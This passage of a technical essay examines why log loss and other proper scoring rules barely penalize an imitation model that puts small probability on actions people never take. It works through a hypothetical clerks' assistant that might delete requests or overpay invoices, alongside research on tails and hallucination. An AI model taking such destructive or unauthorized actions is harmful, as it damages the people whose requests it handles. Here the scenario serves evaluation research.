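| Loss, impossible tokens masked | 1.055851 | 0.792140 |
| Difference | 0.000291 ± 0.000018 | 0.000208 ± 0.000011 |

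The probability of impossible tokens varies between positions, which makes the measured difference slightly uncertain, but the improvement is still clear. Comparing two separate averages, each uncertain by 0.003 nats as in the paper's other measurement, could not have shown it. The larger model's loss was 0.264 nats lower than the smaller model's, a reduction about 900 times as large as the one from masking. Anyone who compared only the total losses would have had no reason to suspect that either model gave probability to impossible tokens.

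The test was possible because of a simple rule that Hayase and colleagues use. Under this kind of tokenizer, a sequence is possible exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is possible, leaving aside an extra step in which most tokenizers first split the text into chunks. The developers of the clerks' assistant have no comparable rule for what a clerk would never do. They could mask the deletion of requests if they thought of it, but the excess may lie on an action that nobody has thought of.

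### Errors accumulate over many steps

An assistant that handles a long case takes many actions, and each is another chance to do something no clerk would do. If Q puts 0.001 on such actions at every step, the probability of at least one in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

Suppose a model assigns 0.1% of its probability at each step to tokens that never occur in real data. The chance that a generated sequence contains at least one of them is about 10% for 100 steps and over 99% for 5,000. But the average test loss per step rises by only 0.001 nats, regardless of sequence length.

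Reporting the loss per case doesn't make the excess easier to find. Over 1,000 steps the excess adds one nat, but if each step is like the decision on an expense claim, the floor for the whole case is about 800 nats. The loss varies between cases, with a standard deviation of about 22 nats if the steps are independent. The developers would need about 2,000 cases to detect a one-nat excess at two standard errors, and 2,000 cases of 1,000 steps contain the same 2 million decisions as before.

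The score also leaves out what Q would do after its first error. When developers compute the loss on a recorded case, they give Q the clerk's actions so far and look up the probability of the clerk's next one. Nobody deleted a request halfway through any recorded case, so the average never includes the probabilities Q would give after such a deletion.

Impossible token sequences show how far such errors can accumulate in trained models. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that removing all impossible sequences from a model's distribution over whole strings and rescaling the rest lowers the forward KL by exactly −log Z, where Z is the probability that a string sampled from the model is possible. This is the same formula as for Q and Q′, with Z = 1 − ε.

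For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss on newspaper text fell by less than 1%, from 161.5 to 160.1 bits per string. But a reduction of 1.4 bits means that Z is 2⁻¹·⁴, or 0.38, so about 62% of the strings the model produces contain at least one sequence that its tokenizer would never produce. The loss on Wikipedia articles fell by the same 1.4 bits, from 248.2 to 246.8, because the reduction does not depend on the test text. Vieira and colleagues estimated the reduction from 2,000 samples of a masked version of the model.

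These errors are harmless in themselves because the tokens still spell ordinary text. Researchers have disagreed about how common they are. Hayase and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found that the errors made up a negligible share of the model's distribution, but later work, including that of Vieira and colleagues, came to the opposite conclusion. The answer depends heavily on whether one counts tokens or whole strings.

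### Confident errors in long strings

Averaging over a long string can also hide an underestimate. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), Veličković, Barbero and colleagues prove this for copying a string of zeros and ones. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so both rank models in the same order. The theorem applies to Transformers with most of the common position encodings, provided they always output the more probable bit.

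Suppose such a model can copy every prefix of some infinite string and gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently large length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly, even though its average log loss on that string is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If γ = 0, meaning the model is certain of every correct bit, its average loss on these strings approaches zero as they get longer.

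The proof changes one bit of a long string. By an earlier theorem, changing a small enough fraction of the model's input hardly changes its output, so the model still writes out the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but it has an upper limit because the proof assumes numerical safeguards that keep probabilities above a fixed minimum. Divided by the length of the string, that loss becomes negligible. Veličković and colleagues observed the same pattern when they asked Google's Gemma 3 4B to copy a row of 0s ending in a 1. As the row grew longer, the model became less likely to reproduce the final 1, while its average loss on the row approached its loss on a row of 0s alone. The results were noisy because Gemma sometimes tried to end the line early.

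They also show that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time and always gives its answer a probability of 60%. Its average loss is 0.714 nats. A model that always gives its answer a probability of 90% must be right about 72% of the time to match that loss, so at 70% accuracy it would rank lower despite being much more accurate. In an experiment, a small Transformer had to determine whether a string contained an odd number of ones. Lower loss went with higher accuracy on strings of the lengths used in training. This relationship did not hold on much longer strings, where the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst losses.

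In all these cases the model gives too little probability to an answer that is in the test data. The loss on that answer is high, so a developer would find the wrong bit by looking at the largest loss in each copied string instead of the average. In the clerks' file, the largest loss is only 0.001 nats higher under Q than under P.

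## Would another proper scoring rule do better?

Log loss is one proper scoring rule among many, so the developers could evaluate Q with a different one. The usual alternative is the Brier score, also called quadratic loss. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, give its formula along with several others. When a person takes action a, the Brier loss of Q is

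Σ Q(b)² − 2Q(a),

where the sum runs over every possible action b. On average, this exceeds the loss of P by Σ (Q(b) − P(b))². In the standard example, each difference Q(b) − P(b) equals ε(R(b) − P(b)), and no action has positive probability under both R and P. The penalty for the excess is therefore

ε² (Σ R(b)² + Σ P(b)²).

Neither sum can exceed 1, so the penalty is at most 2ε², or 0.000002. The penalty under log loss is 0.001, at least 500 times as large.

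However, the units differ, and multiplying a scoring rule by a million doesn't change how it ranks models. A fairer comparison is the number of records at which each rule's penalty equals two standard errors. For example, the clerk approves a claim, asks for a receipt or rejects the claim with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Q might put its excess of 0.001 on deleting the claim.

| Rule | Loss when a person takes action a | Penalty for the excess | Records needed |
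|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −ln Q(a) | 0.0010 | 2 million |
| Brier score | Σ Q(b)² − 2Q(a) | 0.0000015 | 400 billion |
| Spherical score | −Q(a)/√(Σ Q(b)²) | 0.0000007 | 1 trillion |

These numbers assume that the developers know what P itself would score, which under log loss is the entropy floor.

Ordinary errors also hide the excess more under the Brier score than under log loss. In the earlier expense-claims example, the model that approved too few claims has a penalty 27 times that of the excess under log loss and 13,000 times under the Brier score. Log loss is therefore among the more sensitive of the usual rules.

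### Near misses and disasters

Log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. It therefore penalizes excess probability equally whether the model puts it on a near miss, such as approving a claim with a typing error in the note, or on deleting the claim. The statistician José Bernardo proved in 1979 that essentially no other proper scoring rule is local when there are more than two possible outcomes.

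The Brier score sums over the whole forecast, so it is not local, but this doesn't help because the sum depends on how concentrated the excess is. In the clerk's case, the penalty is 1.54 millionths if the excess lies on one action and 0.54 millionths if it is spread over a million actions. Deleting a claim and answering it in verse add the same penalty if they have the same probability.

To treat them differently, a rule must use a measure of distance between outcomes. For numerical outcomes, weather forecasters commonly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every number z, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, subtracts 1 if the actual outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise, and squares the difference. The score is the integral of these squares over all z.

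Suppose a clerk always pays a certain invoice in full, $1,000, and Q does too except one time in a thousand. If Q pays $10,000 that one time, the CRPS penalty is 0.001² × $9,000, or about one cent. If it pays $1 million, the penalty is about $1, the same as for a model that always pays $1,001. So CRPS penalizes a distant error more, but it still squares the small probability. For actions that are not numbers, someone would first have to decide how far each action is from the ordinary ones.

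The choice of rule can still affect how much spare probability a model ends up with. If the true distribution is normal, log loss penalizes a forecast with half the true standard deviation more than one with twice it (0.81 against 0.32), while CRPS penalizes the wider forecast more (0.092 standard deviations against 0.046). Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, where forecasters who gave narrow ranges generally ranked at least as high under CRPS as under log loss. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) found that the rule used in fine-tuning changed how well models performed, although every strictly proper rule has the same optimum. A developer could therefore get narrower forecasts by training on CRPS, but would still need another way to check the probability that remains in the tails.

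### A limit on proper rules

The small penalties in the table are not peculiar to those rules. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a general bound in a few lines. Let L(Q, P) be the expected loss of forecast Q when people act according to P. Now imagine that people acted according to Q itself, the mixture (1 − ε)P + εR. A share 1 − ε of their actions would come from P and the rest from R, so

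L(Q, Q) = (1 − ε) L(Q, P) + ε L(Q, R).

If people act according to Q, a proper rule cannot give P a better expected score than Q, so L(Q, Q) is at most L(P, Q), which equals (1 − ε) L(P, P) + ε L(P, R). If they act according to R, Q cannot do better than R, so L(Q, R) is at least L(R, R). Substituting both inequalities into the equation and dividing by 1 − ε gives

L(Q, P) − L(P, P) ≤ (ε/(1 − ε)) × (L(P, R) − L(R, R)).

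The left side is the penalty for the excess. The last bracket, which does not depend on ε, is how much worse P would score than R if people acted according to R. If that amount is finite, the penalty must approach zero as ε does. For the clerk and the Brier score, the bracket is 1.54 and the bound is 0.00154, a thousand times the actual penalty.

Brehmer and Strokorb apply this bound to the tails of distributions of numbers. They treat two tails as equivalent if the distributions have the same largest possible value and the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding x approaches a positive, finite number as x approaches that value. Suppose R has a heavier tail than P. Then the ratio for Q and P, which is 1 − ε plus ε times the ratio for R and P, grows without limit however small ε is. So a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected loss arbitrarily close to the best possible.

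For instance, suppose the chance that a clerk's payment exceeds x thousand dollars is e⁻ˣ under P and 1/(1 + x)² under R. With ε = 0.001, Q makes payments above $20,000 about 1,100 times too likely, and payments above $50,000 about 2 × 10¹⁵ times too likely. Q's CRPS is $0.00003 worse than P's, and its log loss is less than 0.001 nats worse.

The same argument covers the largest possible payment. If clerks never pay more than $10,000 and R includes payments of up to $1 million, the largest possible payment under Q is $1 million for every positive ε. Asking a forecaster for only the maximum, instead of a whole distribution, doesn't help. If a score makes $10,000 the best answer under P and $1 million the best answer under R, $10,000 still has the better expected score under Q when ε is small, because expected scores change in proportion to ε. Brehmer and Strokorb conclude that no scoring function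 can have the true maximum as its unique best answer in general.

The theorem assumes that L is finite for every pair of distributions considered, though Brehmer and Strokorb note that the argument needs only some of these values to be finite. Log loss violates even the weaker condition in the standard example, because P gives the actions in A no probability and its loss would be infinite if people took them. The bound is infinite too, but the direct calculation, −ln(1 − ε), still approaches zero as ε does. The bound holds for any kind of action, while the theorem about tails concerns numerical outcomes. Both concern expected loss, which developers could measure exactly only with unlimited data, so sampling noise is an additional problem.

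Using many rules at once does not avoid the problem either. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) consider the largest penalty given by any rule in a collection of proper rules. Suppose this penalty stays above some fixed amount for every forecast with a heavier tail than the truth. They prove that if the truth instead had a heavier tail, a forecast of the original distribution would receive an unlimited penalty, however slight the difference between the two. A trivial example is the collection made by multiplying one rule by 1, 10, 100 and so on. It detects every error but cannot show which of two imperfect models is better.

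Less extreme properties of the tail are easier to score. One example is expected shortfall, which banks use to measure the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* that a scoring function can assess this average together with the threshold where the worst 1% begins, but that in general none can assess the average alone. If clerks never pay more than $10,000 and Q pays $1 million one time in a thousand, the average of Q's largest 1% of payments is over $100,000. Such a score could expose the excess, but only because the developers had chosen to measure dollars. It would not be affected by an excess of deleted requests.

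### Can a rule penalize small probabilities more?

The theorem allows a rule to have a large penalty at ε = 0.001, as long as the penalty approaches zero as ε does. One can construct such a rule from its entropy, the expected loss of P itself. If the entropy is a sum Σ h(P(a)) for some concave function h, the penalty for putting probability ε on a single action that nobody takes is h(ε) − εh′(ε), plus a much smaller amount for the ordinary actions. Log loss has h(p) = −p ln p, which gives ε, and the Brier score has h(p) = −p², which gives ε². An h that rises more steeply near zero gives a larger penalty.

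Powers below one have this property. With h(p) = pᵅ, where α is between 0 and 1, the penalty is (1 − α)εᵅ. For ε = 0.001, it is 0.016 at α = ½ and 0.45 at α = 0.1. At α = ½, the loss when a person takes action a is

½ (1/√Q(a) + Σ √Q(b)).

This rule is strictly proper and penalizes the excess 16 times as heavily as log loss does. For the clerk with three actions, 1,800 records would be enough to detect the excess at two standard errors, if the developers knew what P would score.

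But the loss is very large when a rare action does occur. If Q gives an action a probability of 10⁻⁹ and it appears in the records, even through a typing error, the loss is about 15,800, which is as much as the excess adds over a million records. Under log loss, the same action would add as much as the excess does over about 20,000 records.

No proper scoring rule can avoid this trade-off entirely, because Brehmer and Strokorb's inequality also works in reverse. If a proper rule penalizes an excess of 0.001 by 0.016 per record, then its penalty for a model that rules out those actions, when people do act according to R, must be at least 999 times as large, or about 16 per record. For the power rule, that penalty is infinite.

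Genuine rare actions cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the clerk also has 1,000 unusual but legitimate responses, each with probability 10⁻⁶, which together make up a thousandth of all decisions.

| | Three actions | Three actions and 1,000 rare ones |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss of P | 0.802 | 0.816 |
| Expected loss of P under the power rule, α = ½ | 1.600 | 2.599 |
| Records needed with log loss | 2 million | 2.6 million |
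| Records needed with the power rule | 1,800 | 4 million |

The power rule loses its whole advantage, because its loss is 500 whenever one of the rare responses occurs. Its floor also becomes harder to estimate, because whether these rare responses exist changes the floor by 63 times the penalty for the excess, compared with 14 times under log loss. The rule is useless for whole letters, because if the entropy of a letter is 300 nats, the rule's floor is at least e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵.

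The power rule also penalizes the wrong kind of excess probability. At α = ½, the penalty for spreading a probability of 0.001 evenly over a million odd but harmless actions is 1,000 times the penalty for putting it all on one disastrous action.

### Weighting rare events

Another obvious idea is to count some records more than others. Suppose the developers care especially about referrals to the legal department, which clerks make one time in 1,000, and they multiply the log loss on those records by 100. The forecast with the lowest expected loss then gives referrals a probability of

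(100 × 0.001)/(100 × 0.001 + 0.999) = 0.091,

which is 91 times too high. In general, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the best forecast proportional to the true probability times the weight. The weighted rule is no longer proper, and it rewards overestimates of exactly the events that the developers care about.

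The limiting case is evaluating forecasts only when an extreme event has happened, which makes a forecaster who always predicts calamity look good. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always 2.5 units too high. Over all outcomes, the average log loss was 1.22 for the perfect forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.30 for the perfect forecaster and 1.88 for the extremist.

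They found similar reversals in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. When they considered only quarters with unusually high inflation, all four of their models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who know they will be evaluated only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of those events. A developer who tested imitators only on records of unusual behaviour would create the same incentive and favour models that overestimate the probability of such behaviour more.

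Some proper scoring rules emphasize part of the distribution. The censored likelihood score applies the full log loss to outcomes inside a chosen region and scores outcomes outside it using only their total probability. If the region is A, no recorded action falls inside it, and the loss on every record is −ln(1 − Q(A)), or 0.0010005. The penalty is no larger than before, but ordinary actions no longer add noise, and the lowest achievable expected loss is zero if clerks never take actions in A. However, this score only measures Q(A), which the developers could compute directly if they knew A. The related conditional likelihood score assesses only the shape of the forecast inside the region, so its loss is zero on every record, whatever Q(A) is.

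Even properly weighted scores can mislead when the region they emphasise contains no observations. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared two forecasts, one of which had too light a tail. As they moved the region further into the tail, the censored likelihood score and a weighted version of CRPS increasingly favoured the lighter-tailed forecast, even though it was further from the truth. With no outcome in the region, these scores favour whichever forecast gives the region less probability. If clerks take some action in A once in 100,000 requests, a model that rules it out will probably score better on a file of 10,000 records.

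Lerch and colleagues also give a theoretical reason not to expect much from reweighting. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on statistical tests, the most powerful way to decide between two fully specified distributions is to compare their likelihoods, which means comparing their total log losses. In their simulations, ordinary log loss often detected a wrong tail more reliably than the weighted scores. Log loss would therefore already be the right way to tell P and Q apart if the developers could write down both, but they have only Q.

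### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues therefore propose checking the tail directly instead of including it in an average score. For outcomes that are numbers, they choose a high threshold t and compute the occurrence ratio,

(number of outcomes above t)/(sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t).

A ratio below one means the model overestimates how often such outcomes occur. If clerks never pay more than $10,000 and Q does so one time in a thousand, Q's probabilities for such payments add up to 10 over 10,000 requests, but the clerks make none. If Q's rate were correct, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000.

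The ratio is informative because it divides by the forecast probability. If Q makes an event k times too likely, the expected ratio is 1/k however rare the event is, and the error loosens a quantilizer's cap by a factor of k. But the penalty under an average score shrinks with the event's probability. Rarer events still require more records, because the sum of the forecast probabilities must be large enough for the event's absence to be evidence of an overestimate.

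Tail calibration also requires the model to predict the right severity for outcomes above t. A tenth of these outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the model's predicted distribution for them, and likewise for other fractions. Both checks are needed because a model that doubles every probability in the tail still passes the severity check. The formal definition requires both conditions to hold in the limit as t approaches the largest possible outcome.

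Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They corrected the raw forecasts once with a logistic distribution and once with a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better and looked reliable in the usual checks, but its tail was far too light. The other version was much better calibrated for heavy rain, but a developer who chose by average CRPS would have rejected it.

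*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error in forecasts of record heat in 2022. A standard statistical correction of the European physics-based forecasts improved their Brier score for records by 14%, but the corrected forecasts had an occurrence ratio of 0.72, meaning they predicted about 39% more records than occurred. The AI model WeatherNext2 had a ratio of 0.97. Checking only the records that occurred would have missed this difference, because 9–16% of them exceeded every forecast in the corrected set and 9–17% exceeded every WeatherNext2 forecast.

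Developers can also train for tail calibration, but this can worsen overall calibration. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) fitted three kinds of model to British wind speeds, from a simple formula to a neural generative model. None was calibrated for strong winds, so using a more flexible model did not solve the problem. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the simplest model's training improved its tail calibration by 65% but made its overall calibration 187% worse. Giving strong winds extra weight in CRPS improved tail calibration by 45% and worsened overall calibration by only 14%.

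The test results can depend on the threshold. In the rainfall study, the best forecasts passed the test of occurrence at 5 millimetres (p = 0.59) but did poorly at 15 (p = 0.04). The test of severity showed the reverse, with p-values of 0.00 at 5 millimetres and 0.83 at 15. A high threshold leaves few observations, and a low one may not represent the tail. Allen and colleagues have no single test that combines the two checks. No finite set of records can confirm what happens beyond its largest outcome.

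Averages over different situations can also conceal errors. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who passes the basic version of the test despite giving extreme outcomes 1.5 times their true probability half the time and half their true probability the rest of the time. They suggest repeating the checks within groups of similar cases. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) instead estimates how the forecast errs in each situation and uses the estimate to correct the forecast. Such methods need enough comparable cases to learn from.

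The clerks' actions pose a more basic problem, because they have no natural order and therefore no tail. The developers could rank them by the score the quantilizer uses. If deleting a request scores higher than anything clerks do, the occurrence ratio above the clerks' best score is zero, and a few thousand records are enough to reveal the overestimate. But if some legitimate actions score just as high, the clerks' actions will sometimes exceed the threshold too, and an underestimate of those actions can cancel the overestimate of deletions.

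## Do trained models make this error while scoring well?

The standard example assumes an excess of 0.001. Checking whether trained models have such an excess requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for human behaviour. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore replaced people with a language model, whose probabilities can be computed. They sampled sentences from it, trained other models on the samples, and compared the trained models' probabilities for each sentence with the original model's.

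### A language with known probabilities

The stand-in for P was GPT-2 medium, a Transformer trained from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and sampled at a temperature of 0.85. Temperature divides a model's scores before they become probabilities, and a value below 1 shifts probability toward the likely words.

The imitators were GPT-2 models of several sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. LeBrun and colleagues trained them on 1 million of these sentences and kept the versions with the lowest held-out loss. They then drew 500,000 new sentences and computed ln Q(x) − ln P(x) for each, which is negative if the imitator gives the sentence too little probability.

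For most of the sentences, ln Q(x) − ln P(x) was negative, where P(x) is a sentence's true probability and Q(x) is the imitator's estimate, and it was more negative for rarer sentences. This is partly a mathematical necessity, because the average of this difference over samples from P is −KL(P‖Q), which is negative for any imperfect imitator. The average can also be negative within a group of sentences whose total probability is exactly right. If Q gives one of two equally likely sentences 1.5 times its true probability and the other half, the average is −0.14. The larger errors on rare sentences therefore show that the imitators were less accurate there, but they don't measure how much probability was missing.

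The missing probability did not go to common sentences, so LeBrun and colleagues looked for it in altered ones. They applied up to 30 successive random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and produced 15 million altered sentences, most of them ungrammatical. The imitator's estimates were about right on average after a few edits and too high after more. It also overestimated most strings of randomly chosen tokens.

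This is the error in the standard example, but the experiment shows only its direction, not its size. If a garbled sentence has a log-probability of −200 under P and −150 under Q, Q overestimates its probability by a factor of 5 × 10²¹ but would still almost never produce it. There are so many garbled sentences that their total probability under Q could still be large, and an average of log ratios doesn't reveal that total. In this experiment, P is itself a neural network that gives every string some probability, so no sentence is strictly impossible.

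LeBrun and colleagues trained further models on 30 million sentences, in 60 fresh batches of 500,000. The errors shrank at first as the training data increased, then levelled off. For GPT-2 medium, held-out perplexity fell from 25.4 to 21.6, and this better-scoring model was the one that overestimated the altered sentences. Starting from OpenAI's published GPT-2 weights lowered perplexity to 20.9 with only 1 million sentences, but the model still underestimated rare sentences the most.

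The errors were larger when the artificial language was more predictable. If the same holds for human conduct, models that imitate clerks may make larger errors, because clerks' decisions are mostly routine. The experiment was easier than the real task in that P and most of the imitators had the same architecture. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language probably has less structure than a natural one, which could affect the results.

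### Would larger models still do it?

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent measurement is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026). Krestnikov trained small Transformers on worked solutions to mathematical problems. Most runs mixed correct and incorrect solutions, but some control runs used only correct ones. In the control runs, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of about 18 incorrect ones that never occurred in the training text.

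| Parameters | Share of probability on incorrect solutions | Corresponding increase in log loss, −ln(1 − ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 35.9% | 0.44 nats |
| 12 million | 6.8% | 0.070 nats |
| 26 million | 2.7% | 0.027 nats |
| 86 million | 0.3% | 0.003 nats |

The last column assumes that the share is the same for every problem and ignores all other strings. A model 25 times larger had about a hundredth of the excess, so size clearly helped. But the largest model still put three times as much probability on these few strings as the standard example puts on the whole of A. Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case because a rule determines the correct answer, whereas no such rule determines what a clerk will write.

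For ordinary text, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) predicts slow improvement as training data grows. Its simplified model counts the tokens in its training data and goes astray when it generates a token that appeared there only once. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to r^(−α), the chance of going astray at each step is roughly proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. The paper estimates α at about 1.5 for a collection of programming solutions, so halving the chance would take eight times as much data. For Wikipedia articles and short stories, α is about 1, and more data would hardly help. The prediction may be too pessimistic because neural networks, unlike this model, can generalize from one rare word to another.

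### Truth plus smoothing

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, propose thinking of a language model's forecast for the next word as

Q = λP + (1 − λ)U,

where U is close to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. This is the standard example with ε = 1 − λ, except that U also covers words that people do use. The idea is that a neural network trained on log loss ends up hedging much as the developers of n-gram models did on purpose. λ can vary with the context but stays above some constant, for which they suggest 0.8.

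If this account is right, the excess is easy to remove. With λ = 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a word that people never use in a given context has a probability of at most about 0.000004, so any word with a higher probability must be one that people sometimes use there. Developers could therefore use truncation sampling, which sets the smallest probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p.

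Hewitt and colleagues point out that top-p often removes too many words. After "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p = 0.95 removes every other possible next word. Their method removes a word only if its probability is both below a fixed threshold, such as 0.0009, and low given how many words are plausible in that context. Readers judged long documents generated this way more plausible than those from earlier methods.

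That supports the method more than the theory behind it. Nobody can check the formula on natural text, because P is unknown. Hewitt and colleagues call the formula idealized, and they say the "most tenuous" assumption is probably a further one, that contexts with many plausible words have less smoothing. Their clearest demonstration uses a 5-gram model to which they added a uniform distribution themselves. The model writes sensible phrases until it draws a word from the uniform part, and then it produces nonsense because the resulting context did not appear in its training data.

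The impossible tokens discussed earlier count against the assumption that U is nearly uniform. OLMo 2 1B gave "ld" a probability of 0.0005 in a position where its tokenizer never produces it. This is more than a hundred times the maximum of 0.000004. The excess was concentrated on a different way of spelling the right word.

Truncation does not remove a concentrated excess. If Q puts its entire 0.001 on deleting a request, deletion is as probable as a referral to the legal department, and any threshold that rules out deletions also rules out referrals. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures this side effect in text by the exclusion rate, the share of words in human writing that a truncated model could never have produced. A single such word in a test file makes the truncated model's log loss infinite, so developers who truncate have to report the log loss of the original model instead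 of the one they sample from.

The damage done by the tail varies among current models. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 magnifies the tail. A word that was a million times less likely than the most likely word becomes only about 40,000 times less likely. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions, mostly because they stopped producing coherent answers. Truncation restored almost all of those points. The other seven models lost at most 10 points.

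At a temperature of 1.0, where a model samples from its own unmodified probabilities, truncation had mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B had already lost 8 points on the multiple-choice questions, and two truncation methods each raised its accuracy by about 11 points. No method clearly improved the six more robust models on which La Rosa tried truncation, but 50 questions per task were too few to rule out an improvement of up to 9 points. These models had also been trained further to follow instructions, so they no longer simply imitated text.

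### Better text from a model with a worse score

In the cases so far, models with good scores put probability in the wrong places. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) varied how much probability a model gives to rare words and examined both its score and its text. They used distillation, training student models to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher, a 34-million-parameter model that wrote simple children's stories. One student learned from all of the teacher's probabilities. Three others learned from only the 40, 15 and 5 most probable tokens at each step, respectively, with those tokens' probabilities rescaled to sum to one and all others set to zero.

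Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then rated continuations of 200 stories from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Mean log loss (nats) | Median log loss (nats) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 2.00 |
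| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 2.06 |

The students' ranking by mean log loss is the reverse of their ranking by quality. The top-5 student had the worst loss because it ruled out too many tokens. Its loss was above 10 nats on 2.9% of tokens, compared with 0.6% for the student that learned from all tokens. The top-5 student was less accurate on rare words but wrote slightly better stories.

The improvement is small, though. The gap between the best and worst student is 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24, and none of the models wrote well. The difference between the top-5 student and the teacher, which had the best log loss, could be due to chance. All the stories were generated with top-k sampling at k = 40 and a temperature of 0.8, which removed most of the tail before judging. The experiment therefore can't show how much the tail would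 have harmed stories sampled directly from each model.

Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median loss alongside the mean. Across 15 saved versions of the teacher and its students, the rank correlation between loss and rating was −0.91 for the median and −0.19 for the mean. But across 18 versions of models with ordinary training, which differed in size, learning rate and training time, the correlation for the mean was −0.98. Mean log loss therefore ranks models well when they share a training method, but can fail when a method shifts probability between common and rare words.

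The median would not help the developers of the clerks' assistant. The excess adds 0.0010005 nats to the loss on every record, and therefore to the median. The median also hardly changes if a model assigns zero probability to actions that clerks take once in a thousand requests. Guo and colleagues still treat the mean as the right measure of how closely a model matches a distribution.

### Why calibrated models make errors

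In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training on log loss leads to invalid outputs even if the training text contains none. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

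The argument divides the plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that P puts no probability on E. It then uses Q to tell the two apart. A text counts as valid if Q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. The test set consists half of samples from P and half of errors chosen uniformly at random. The result is

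Q(E) ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to all texts above the threshold.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If an error is above the threshold, Q gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|, which counts directly towards Q(E). If valid texts are below the threshold, P puts some probability below the threshold, and Q must put the same amount there to within δ. Very little of Q's share can be on valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and Q gives each one below the threshold at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

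Minimizing log loss pushes δ toward zero, but only weakly. If Q gives the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a suitable constant and renormalizing Q would lower the loss. A model at a local minimum of the loss should therefore have a δ near zero, if it can make this adjustment. But if P gives these texts half of its probability and Q is off by 0.01, correcting the error lowers the loss by only 0.0002 nats.

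The theorem implies that a calibrated model which cannot distinguish valid texts from errors must produce errors. It does not imply that a low log loss causes errors, since P has the lowest possible log loss and makes none. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" also makes none, but its δ is large and its log loss is poor. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable for all language models, and apply their result to models that have only learned to predict text.

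Birthdays are a good example because no rule predicts them. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss gives each date 1/365, which puts 364/365 of the probability on wrong dates. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, the Good–Turing estimate implies that the model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) earlier proved a version of this for facts in a setting without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

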